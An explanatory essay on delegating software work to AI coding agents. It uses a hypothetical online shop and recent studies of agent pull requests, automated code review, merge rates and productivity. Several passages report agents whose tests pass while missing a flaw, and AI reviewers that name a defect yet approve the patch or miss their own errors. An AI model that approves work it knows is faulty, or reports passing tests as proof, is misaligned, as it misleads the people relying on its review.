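Withholding every test from agents would be a mistake. When *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) let agents see the tests from earlier requests, the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The agents learned from the tests when they had broken something and which names the project used.

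Showing agents more tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work and didn't know it was required, but they don't make up for a lack of ability.

If someone else writes the tests from the requirement, without reading the agent's code, mistakes in that code can't carry over into the tests. A second agent can do this with little effort, although it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the first did, especially if both use the same model. Briefly removing the new code is also worthwhile, because if no test then fails, the tests weren't checking it.

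People can rely mostly on automatic checks when something other than the agent's own reading of the task defines the right answer, and when the agent can't alter the checks. The first half of the shop's rebuild meets both conditions, because the new code must reproduce the totals on last year's orders. The shop could let the agent check its totals against eleven months of those orders and keep December for a final check, provided December includes the same kinds of order. If every total matches, the shop has good reason to trust the calculations for orders like those.

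The rules for foreign customers have no such standard until somebody writes one. The accounts team could work out 20 or 30 totals by hand, for orders that combine vouchers, refunds and different tax rates as customers will, and give the agent only half. This doesn't require reading code, and one of the totals would reveal a £10 voucher taken off before tax instead of after. Somebody still has to read the code, because correct totals don't show whether the next developer can understand it.

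## Who reviews the agent's work, and how well?

After the online shop's agent fixes the lost discounts, it opens a pull request, and somebody has to decide whether to merge it. That decision depends on more than whether the tests pass. Another developer may be replacing the whole checkout next week, in which case the shop doesn't need the fix. The fix may put a pricing rule in the delivery code, where nobody will think to look for it. It may give the right totals but still let customers choose their own discount. The code may also be so tangled that the next developer breaks it.

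Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, credits automatic review tools with catching bugs and security flaws, but argues that only people can judge whether a team should make a change at all. No such tool, he writes, will warn that a correct piece of restructuring is a waste of time because the company plans to drop the feature next quarter. (A tool that could read the company's plans might, so this depends partly on what people let it read.)

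### One pull request, from description to decision

Suppose the agent's pull request changes 90 lines in four files and passes every test.

The reviewer starts with the stated intent. According to the description, a valid discount should survive any edit a customer makes before paying, which matches the task. The reviewer also checks that no other open pull request fixes the same bug and that the list of changed files shows none of the cleanup the task ruled out.

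The reviewer looks at the plan next. `basket.py`, `checkout.py` and `shipping.py` used to calculate totals separately. The agent has written one function for all three, which suits the design because a later change is less likely to leave out the discount. But the function gets the discount percentage from the checkout page, which sends it with the new address, so the reviewer makes a note to look at that closely.

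Reading the tests before the code shows how the agent understood the requirement. Each kind of edit has one test, which checks that a £100 order with 10% off and £5 delivery costs £95. The log shows that these tests failed on the old code, and the agent hasn't altered any existing test. However, none of the tests sends an incorrect percentage.

Most of the 90 lines only redirect calls to the new function, so the reviewer skims them and focuses on the lines that handle money or accept data from outside. In those lines, the server applies whatever discount percentage the customer's browser sends, so anyone who can edit a web request could set their own discount.

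In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) wants every pull request to include evidence that it works, so that reviewers can concentrate on risk, intent and accountability. The agent has attached a recording of a test order whose total stays at £95 after a change of address. The reviewer repeats the order on a test copy of the shop, changes the percentage in the request to 90, and gets a total of £15.

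So the reviewer sends the pull request back. The server should look up the percentage from the code saved with the order, and a new test should send a false percentage. If the revised version passes, the reviewer merges it.

### How often projects accept agents' pull requests

Most research on real reviews uses the same dataset, which *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes. It contains 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the first version, which had 456,535. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The subset ends in July 2025, so its pull requests come from much weaker agents than today's.

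*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 closed pull requests from this subset that had at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. The projects merged 69.3% of them, but the share varied by task type.

| Task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Restructuring code | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
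| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Speed improvements | 55.4% |

Agents may be better at writing documentation than at making code run faster, or reviewers may be less strict about documentation. Differences between types of task also make overall rankings of agents misleading, because the agents did different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

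The rates also depend on which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an average acceptance rate of 45%, compared with 68% in Pinna and colleagues' selection. For bug fixes, *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study that found a rejection rate of 46.41%, compared with 34% in the table. Comparisons between agents' and humans' pull requests are more consistent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one study in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, and another that found the same for Claude Code even when the same developers had submitted both kinds.

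A rejection doesn't always mean that the agent wrote bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 35.7% they found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons. For example, somebody had already made the same change, a newer pull request had replaced the rejected one, or the developer had only been trying out the agent. In the other 33.1%, nobody left a visible reason.

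*Reviewing Beyond the Change* also summarises other research, including two studies of why pull requests were rejected. One annotated rejections by hand and mostly found abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. The other looked only at rejected pull requests with review comments and found that the main reason for rejection was faults in how the code worked. The studies can both be right, because reviewers have more reason to comment when they have found a fault. A duplicate isn't a coding error, but it is still a failure of delegation, because somebody asked for a change that the project didn't need.

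### Why a merge doesn't prove quality

Many of these pull requests received little visible review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 39.7% of those in the subset drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. Developers may still have read some of the others. Three of the five agents (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) submit their work under the name of whoever started them, so a developer who reads the code carefully and then merges it may leave no record of the review.

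Usually, a single developer reviews the agent's work. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests by who had reviewed and edited them. In 78.9% of cases, one person read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and merged it. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that several people handled. New features were more common among the single-reviewer pull requests and bug fixes among the others, so the similar merge rates don't show that extra reviewers are useless.

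Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1% of them, the record showed neither a revision after feedback nor a correction by the reviewer. Reviewers visibly intervened in 15.4%, usually to deal with missing tests, configuration or the project's conventions rather than the main code. The records don't show whether most of the changes needed no correction or reviewers approved them without careful review.

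None of this research follows the code after the merge to count later repairs and reversals. If the shop's reviewer had looked only at the test results and approved the fix that let customers choose their own discount, it would have counted as a success in all of these studies. The decision to merge also depends on who makes it and when. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged.

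Some faults appear only under real use. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports a New Relic study in which technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's at review, although it caused nearly twice as many critical faults once it ran. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems and relied on what leaders told it, so the figure deserves little weight. But a reviewer who only reads code could plausibly miss faults that depend on heavy traffic or unusual data.

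### How well models find faults

According to a study cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects that adopt coding agents now get more automated review than human review. So it matters how much the automated reviewers find.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns the problems that human reviewers raised in 184 pull requests into tests. Each review tool comments on the same pull requests, and a coding agent revises the code in response. The tests then show how many of those problems the tool's comments helped to fix.

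| Review tool | Comments per pull request | Points about behaviour settled | Points about structure settled | All points settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Claude Code covered the most points, but it wrote about 18 comments for each point it covered, compared with about 7 for Codex. The comments that matched none of the points were not all false alarms, because a model can find a real fault that the human reviewers missed, which the benchmark does not count.

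*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reports similar results on 350 pull requests. Eight models that saw only the changed lines and a summary found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also included surrounding code. But the prompts contained at most about 2,500 tokens, and the models couldn't search the project, so an agent that can search it might do better.

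*OpenCodeReview* (2026) counts unmatched comments more directly. Depending on the model, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known issues with 7% to 8% precision, or 13% with 16% precision. At 8% precision, a developer reads 12 or 13 comments for each one that matches a known issue. The researchers' own tool had 25% to 38% precision but found only 12% to 20% of the issues. Its higher precision needs independent confirmation because they were testing their own product against a rival.

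Telling a model to look harder may not improve its reviews. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models tend to criticise correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at confirming which of its findings are real.

A reviewer can reduce that problem by demonstrating each fault, as the shop's reviewer did with the £15 order. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested the recent Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, such as an input and the output it gave. Most of the false alarms were about behaviour that the project's official fix shares, so some may have been fair criticism of that fix.

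A model could identify a defect and still approve the patch. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting, and its reviews had named the defect in 16 of them. A team that merges automatically when the model approves would have merged all 16. Teams that rely on such a model would benefit from reading its findings as well as its verdict.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

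If one reviewer misses a lot, a team can add another. Suppose 20 changes out of 100 are defective. A first reviewer who catches 70% of them finds 14 and misses 6. A second reviewer catches 60% of defects. If their misses are independent, the number of defects left is:

20 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) = 2.4

But the second reviewer's overall rate doesn't determine how many of those particular 6 defects they catch.

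| How the reviewers' misses are related | Caught among the 6 | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| The second catches everything the first missed | 6 | 0 |
| Independent | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| The second misses everything the first missed | 0 | 6 |

The second reviewer catches 12 of the 20 defects in every row, so a team has to look at which defects both reviewers miss to tell which row it is in. Testing each reviewer separately won't show this. Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If each of the two wrongly rejects 10% of the 80 sound changes, independently of the other, together they stop about 15 instead of 8.

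An agent that reviews its own work is probably closer to the bottom row. If it misunderstood the shop's policy, its review is likely to repeat the mistake, as are the tests it writes.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) gives an example from converting programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3, so a line copied unchanged can alter a program's results without causing an error. When the models reviewed their own conversions, they caught about 68% of such changes in behaviour, but the rate varied widely between models. One model approved all of its own errors, while the model that made the most errors caught them all. In some reviews, a model correctly explained the difference between the two versions and then wrongly concluded that its code behaved as before.

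An agent may review its own code better in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research on a "self-correction blind spot", in which models fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error in somebody else's. The average blind spot rate across 14 open models was 64.5%. None was a reasoning model, so the rate may be lower for current agents. In a new session, the code is presented as outside work, without the reasoning that produced it. The reviewing agents on the Bun port worked this way.

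A fresh session still uses the same model, however. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that 52.2% of the distinct findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both. A second run therefore turns up new findings, but both runs may still miss the same problems. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence either. The same paper cites a study of over 350 models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time; chance alone would produce about 33% on questions with four options. The more accurate models had more errors in common.

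The best argument for using several agents anyway is that reviewing code is easier than writing it. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou points out that an author has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to raise one problem worth a second look. He has each reviewing agent look for a different kind of fault and settles their disagreements himself. He admits that the agents have the same blind spots because they use the same base model, and that he can't prove they catch more than he would alone. For protection, he relies on his own final check and on fixed automatic checks that he wrote and read himself. Checks like these, such as a type checker or a comparison with last year's totals, seem a better second reviewer than another copy of the same model because they don't depend on the model's interpretation of the task.

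Many companies still rely on agents to review their own code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. Of the 377 people surveyed in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and so benefits if people worry about self-review.

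### Whether reviewers understand what they approve

In LeadDev's survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When reviewing, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

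TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a similar result from a survey by the testing company TestMu AI, in which 81% of teams had merged AI-generated code that they didn't fully understand. The share shipping such code was 29% among teams that used a second model as a judge and 15% among the others. Teams that generate more code may be more likely both to use a judge and to lose track of what the code does, so the difference doesn't show that the judge caused the problem. TestMu AI also has a product to sell, and neither survey measured understanding directly.

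In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 developers into two groups of 26. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Only one group could use a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. In early pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched platforms and checked screen recordings.

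The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be chance. The scores differed most on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which reviewers need to do. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

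How people used the assistant mattered a great deal.

| What people used the assistant for | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Writing code and explaining it in the same answer | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Answering questions about concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Writing all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
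| Answering a few questions, then writing all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Finding and fixing errors, or checking the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People in the top and fourth rows started in almost the same way, by having the assistant write the code. Those in the top row then asked it questions until they understood the result. However, there were only two people in the top row. People also chose how they worked, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions.

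The quiz came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last. The participants were also learning a new library rather than reviewing code in a project they knew. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people needn't think as much about what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The study is more credible because it comes from a company that sells coding agents, and the result is unfavourable to its products.

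A later experiment with logic puzzles weakly supports the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores rose by 1.95 without AI help and by 1.32 when help was cheap, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual level.

Reviewers can use the same approach as the people who did well. Before approving the shop's fix, a reviewer might ask the agent where the discount percentage comes from, predict what happens if the customer changes it, and then test that prediction. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the flaw.

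### Reading every line or grading by risk

Another LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations require full manual review of AI-generated code. The strongest reason for reviewing everything is that nobody can reliably tell in advance where a fault will be. The shop's lost discounts came from its delivery code, which a team that graded changes by topic might have classed as harmless. In the survey on code review, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

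Reading code changes also teaches people how the system works. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that teams used to learn how their software fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. A team that stops reading them loses this knowledge, and its later reviews may get worse. Many projects also receive few enough agent pull requests for people to read them all. In Raida and Hou's data from mid-2025, the median project received only one or two in three months.

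The case for grading is that busier teams can't read every change attentively, even if the rules require it. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells products in this market, in which the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Suppose one reviewer has ten hours a week for 100 changes. If the reviewer divides the time equally, each change gets six minutes. If 20 of the changes affect prices, payments or customers' data, the reviewer could spend 24 minutes on each of those and still have two hours to read ten of the other 80 properly.

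Osmani would base the amount of review on how much damage a change could do, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. Danjou, whose company sells software for merging code, would merge routine library updates automatically if they pass their checks, and look briefly at restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged. He would save close reading for changes that alter behaviour, affect shared parts of the system or are hard to reverse. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that the company already merges most of its own low-risk changes without human review. It also records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a person check their work until their record improves. Gill gave no figures for how well this works.

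Once a team has more changes than it can read with care, grading them by risk seems the better choice. The grade should depend on what the changed code can affect, not on the agent's description of it. The team should also read a random sample of the changes it graded low-risk in full, because otherwise it can't tell whether those grades are right. The shop might start with rules like these.

| Change | Review |
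|---|---|
| Wording on the help pages | Automatic checks, with a person reading one change in ten |
| New structure for the totals, with every result unchanged on last year's orders | A person reads the plan and samples the code |
| Prices, vouchers, tax or refunds | The developer responsible for pricing reads every line and works out some totals by hand |
| Payment details, logins or the structure of the database | Two people read every line, including one who knows security |

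If the shop finds that a sampled help-page change also alters a price, it should tighten the rule that classed the change as low-risk.

### Who answers for a merged fault

The shop loses money if the fix lets customers choose their own discount, and owes refunds if it overcharges them, no matter who or what wrote the code. The agent can't pay for either mistake, so people at the shop must take responsibility.

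LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. One developer often does both, and then the distinction matters little. When the roles are separate, it seems fairest to hold the requester responsible for what they asked for and the approver for the checks they agreed to make. If nobody approved the change, whoever decided that such changes could merge automatically should be accountable for that decision.

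Copilot and Devin open pull requests under their own accounts, so a project's records may not show who requested the work. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the records name a developer but may not show that an agent wrote the code. The Linux kernel community now requires a tag on AI-assisted patches, according to *Vibe Coding*.

The shop could require such a tag, and the names of the requester and the approver, before any change to its checkout goes live. The pricing approver would also need time set aside to review changes and the authority to refuse them, even on the Thursday before a sale.

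## Does delegation produce more finished software?

The person who approves the online shop's pricing changes can review only so many before a sale, however many the agent submits. So a developer who writes twice as much code with an agent may not give customers twice as much working software. Studies of delegation reach very different answers partly because they count different things.

| Outcome | At the shop | Usual measure | How the measure can mislead |
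|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | The agent changes 90 lines | Lines of code, or commits (saved bundles of changes) | Long code may be worse than short code |
| Changes merged | A reviewer accepts the pull request | Merged pull requests | A developer can split one change into two |
| Features completed | A discount survives every edit at checkout | Closed items in an issue tracker such as Jira | Items differ in size |
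| Software released and used | Customers pay the right price | Releases, downloads, complaints | A release may contain one fix or fifty |

### Much more code and a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study compared autocomplete, interactive agents, which work while a developer supervises, and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. Developers who adopt the newer tools usually keep the older ones, so the main results add up the effects of all three.

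| What the developers produced | Output with all the tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. Releases rose by only 30%, with 10% from autocomplete and 20% from interactive agents. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 140% rise in commits, which is still much larger than the rise in releases.

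The researchers couldn't assign the tools at random, so they used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks. They used the earlier year because developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. They matched on activity because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, and the extra work would otherwise be attributed to the tool.

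The same comparison for two tools that don't use AI, one of them a paid GitHub subscription, showed very small effects. This check makes it unlikely that busy periods explain most of the result, but it doesn't fully rule out that some people adopted an agent because they were about to start a large project.

The percentages are also averages across developers, not increases in the total amount of code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The effects were larger for less active developers, so total output probably rose by less than the percentages in the table.

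The figure for releases leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting a tool, because a percentage change needs a starting value above zero. For Claude Code, that reduced the sample from 17,346 developers to 2,800 and excluded anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. The figure also doesn't measure the size of releases, so a project that releases once a month may put more into each one without showing any increase.

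App store data partly address this objection because they include newcomers. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, more mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to reach a modest audience.

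Either the extra apps are poor or people need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. The stores and public repositories also don't include software that companies write for their own use, which may be where agents help most. Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Microsoft stands to benefit from their finding of a large effect on commits, though not from the small effect on releases.

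### Why more code may add so little

The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far extra code can make up for a shortage of that effort. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace the other.

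Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity is constant. With equal weights, one stage looks like this:

output = (½ × Aᵖ + ½ × Hᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ

Here A is the part that AI supplies and H is human effort, both set to 1 before the AI improves. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes p equal to −3. If A triples and H stays the same:

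output = (½ × 3⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Three times as much AI output therefore gives 24% more finished work. As A grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and finished work approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so extra code can never raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, not the researchers' calibration, but the elasticity matters a great deal whatever the weights.

| Elasticity | AI part doubles | AI part triples | AI part grows tenfold | Highest possible gain |
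|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 73% | 216% | No limit |

(At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of A × H.)

Gains shrink further at every later stage. If the 24% increase passes through a second stage of the same kind, it falls to about 10%. A tool that helps a little with releasing software can therefore be more useful than one that helps enormously with writing it.

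The calculation holds human effort fixed, but a real team can reassign people. If the AI part triples and the team also increases human effort by 50%, output rises by 82% instead of 24%. In this example, the easiest way to get more from an agent is to free somebody's time for the next stage.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from the same shrinking gains it's meant to explain, so it isn't independent proof that people are the bottleneck. Something else that made releases lag behind code, such as a fixed monthly schedule, would also produce a low elasticity. Better evidence would show what happens to the extra code after an agent writes it.

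### Where the extra code goes inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a Harvard working paper, uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks how engineering teams work. The records combine GitHub activity with Jira issues and calendar events, so they show both how much code a company wrote and whether it finished more of the work it had planned. Because companies adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each adopter with those at companies that hadn't yet adopted.

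Their 4 August 2026 edition covers 718 companies and 300 million events. They conclude that assistants and agents both raise coding productivity, but that the gains don't fully carry through to finished software or employment. For agents, they attribute this to code review, which takes longer, involves more comments and sends more changes back for revision.

The paper has gone through several editions with different data, and people often quote numbers from different editions as though they came from one study. According to Jellyfish, an early edition covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant rise in features shipped. Press reports in October, including TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, used data up to March 2026. A revision followed on 14 November, and Woodruff (2026) describes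 it in detail in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After companies adopted agents | October press reports | November revision, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 700 companies, to March 2026 | 655 companies, to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed work | No significant change in closed issues or large features | Resolved issues +13.7%, of borderline significance |
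| Delay | Submission to merge +49% | Submission to approval +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

It was fair to write in the October reports that nobody had detected an increase in finished work. The November figures in the new edition suggest that companies do finish more, though resolved issues rose by less than half as much as pull requests in percentage terms. For the earlier generation of assistants, the effect on resolved issues was still roughly zero.

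Agents may have improved during the five additional months, and teams may have had more practice using them. But the set of companies changed too, so the difference between editions doesn't measure how fast agents are improving. And since 95% of the companies already had agents by March, few companies without them were left for comparison in the latest months.

UA.News reports that Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks. This suggests that companies did not use agents to take on bigger features, a gain that a count of closed issues would miss. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, suggests that companies may have used the time for better tests or for old problems that nobody had recorded as an issue. According to the paper, Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to protect confidential information.

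### Why a moderate rise in changes causes long delays

According to TechRadar, the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. That is a much larger rise than the 23% in pull requests, and a simple model of a queue shows how it can happen. If changes arrive at random, at an average of a per day, and a reviewer can handle c per day, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

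time = 1 / (c − a)

If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 6, each change is finished a quarter of a day after it arrives, on average. If 8 arrive, a third more, the average doubles to half a day, and if 9 arrive, it doubles again to a full day. Reviewers need spare capacity to stay quick, and even a modest amount of extra code can use most of it up.

Companies responded by moving people from coding to review. In Woodruff's account of the November edition, work on coding fell by 22.7% and work on review rose by 43.4%. Reviewers still took 59.9% longer to start on a change and 58.5% longer to review it. The reviews may have taken longer because the changes were larger or needed more correction.

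Review seems to work differently in public projects, where most agents' pull requests get one reviewer and few visible corrections. Help Net Security quotes Raida as saying that even small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months mostly kept to a single reviewer. Woodruff had argued that teams overwhelmed by AI-written code usually approve it without reading it, but he withdrew the claim after seeing the November results. He adds that companies willing to pay for tracking software are probably more disciplined than most.

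### When a company aims to double its merges

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The obstacle was that AI wrote code faster than people could review it. Because the study covers only one company, it can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of better models arriving in the meantime.

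Heavy AI users can apparently come close to such a target. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports figures from LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering work, on 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Developers who used AI on at least three-quarters of their coding days merged 96% more changes per week than a year before, while those who used none merged 3.6% fewer. More productive or senior developers may have been keener to use AI, so the figures don't show how much of the difference AI caused.

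In the same data, agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of human ones. In weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' pull requests were merged in that time. ETN points to a lack of ownership, since a change that no developer regards as their own may have nobody to push it through review.

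A target for merges can also make the count less informative. A company that usually merges ten changes a week could reach a higher target by splitting each change in two, without giving customers anything new. Splitting may be sensible because small changes are easier to review, but the company would need to look at completed features to know whether it had gained anything else.

### Trials with individual developers

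Randomised trials avoid the bias that would arise if keener or busier developers were more likely to choose AI. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of developers an autocomplete assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

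METR's trial in the spring of 2025, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Compared with the predictions, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so one that would otherwise have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

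That figure is now out of date. It came from early 2025 models and a small sample of developers who knew their projects unusually well, which left less for an AI tool to add. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains, because they may not count the time they spend on prompting and checking.

METR tried again with newer tools, but by February 2026 it had no clear result to report, according to Brief's *Why your engineers got coding agents and shipping didn't speed up*. This was partly because many developers were unwilling to do any of their tasks without AI. A randomised trial needs people who will work either with or without AI, and those who refuse probably aren't typical.

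Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers out of ten and makes no difference to the other five. The average saving is 25%. If the five who benefit refuse to join a trial because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, the trial includes only the other five and finds no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because those developers opt out before tasks are assigned.

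The bias therefore probably hides some of the benefit, but the refusals can't be used to estimate how much. People may also refuse because they find working without AI tedious, or because they believe in a gain that doesn't exist, as the developers in the first trial did. Even an unbiased result would measure only how long a task takes one person, not how long colleagues then take to review and release the work.

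### What the code costs later

Most of these studies stop within months of the merge, while a company may have to maintain the code for years. Early signs suggest that this maintenance will take more work. In the November figures, companies wrote 44% more lines of code and resolved 13.7% more issues, so they wrote about 27% more code for each issue they resolved. Some of the extra code may be useful tests, but people and agents will have to read, repair and maintain the rest.

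The extra maintenance builds up slowly. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month and spends 400 of them maintaining its existing code. Each year it adds new code equal to 10% of the original, and maintenance grows in proportion. After three years, maintenance takes 520 hours and leaves 480 for new work. If the team adds 44% more new code each year, or 14.4% of the original instead of 10%, maintenance takes 573 hours and leaves 427, which is 11% less. The difference would be hard to detect in a 30-week study of developers.

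Agents could also reduce the time needed to maintain each line of code. If they cut it by a quarter, the second team would spend about 430 hours on maintenance after three years and have more time for new work than the first team. The extra code is a problem only if the amount of code grows faster than the maintenance time per line falls.

So far the evidence on faults is mixed. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after companies adopted agents, and the estimate was a slight fall. That counts against the claim that agents are flooding companies with broken software. But a bug report may describe anything from a misplaced button to a failed payment system, and the paper has no data on outages. One engineer interviewed for the paper said AI-generated commits had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer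 to approve such code.

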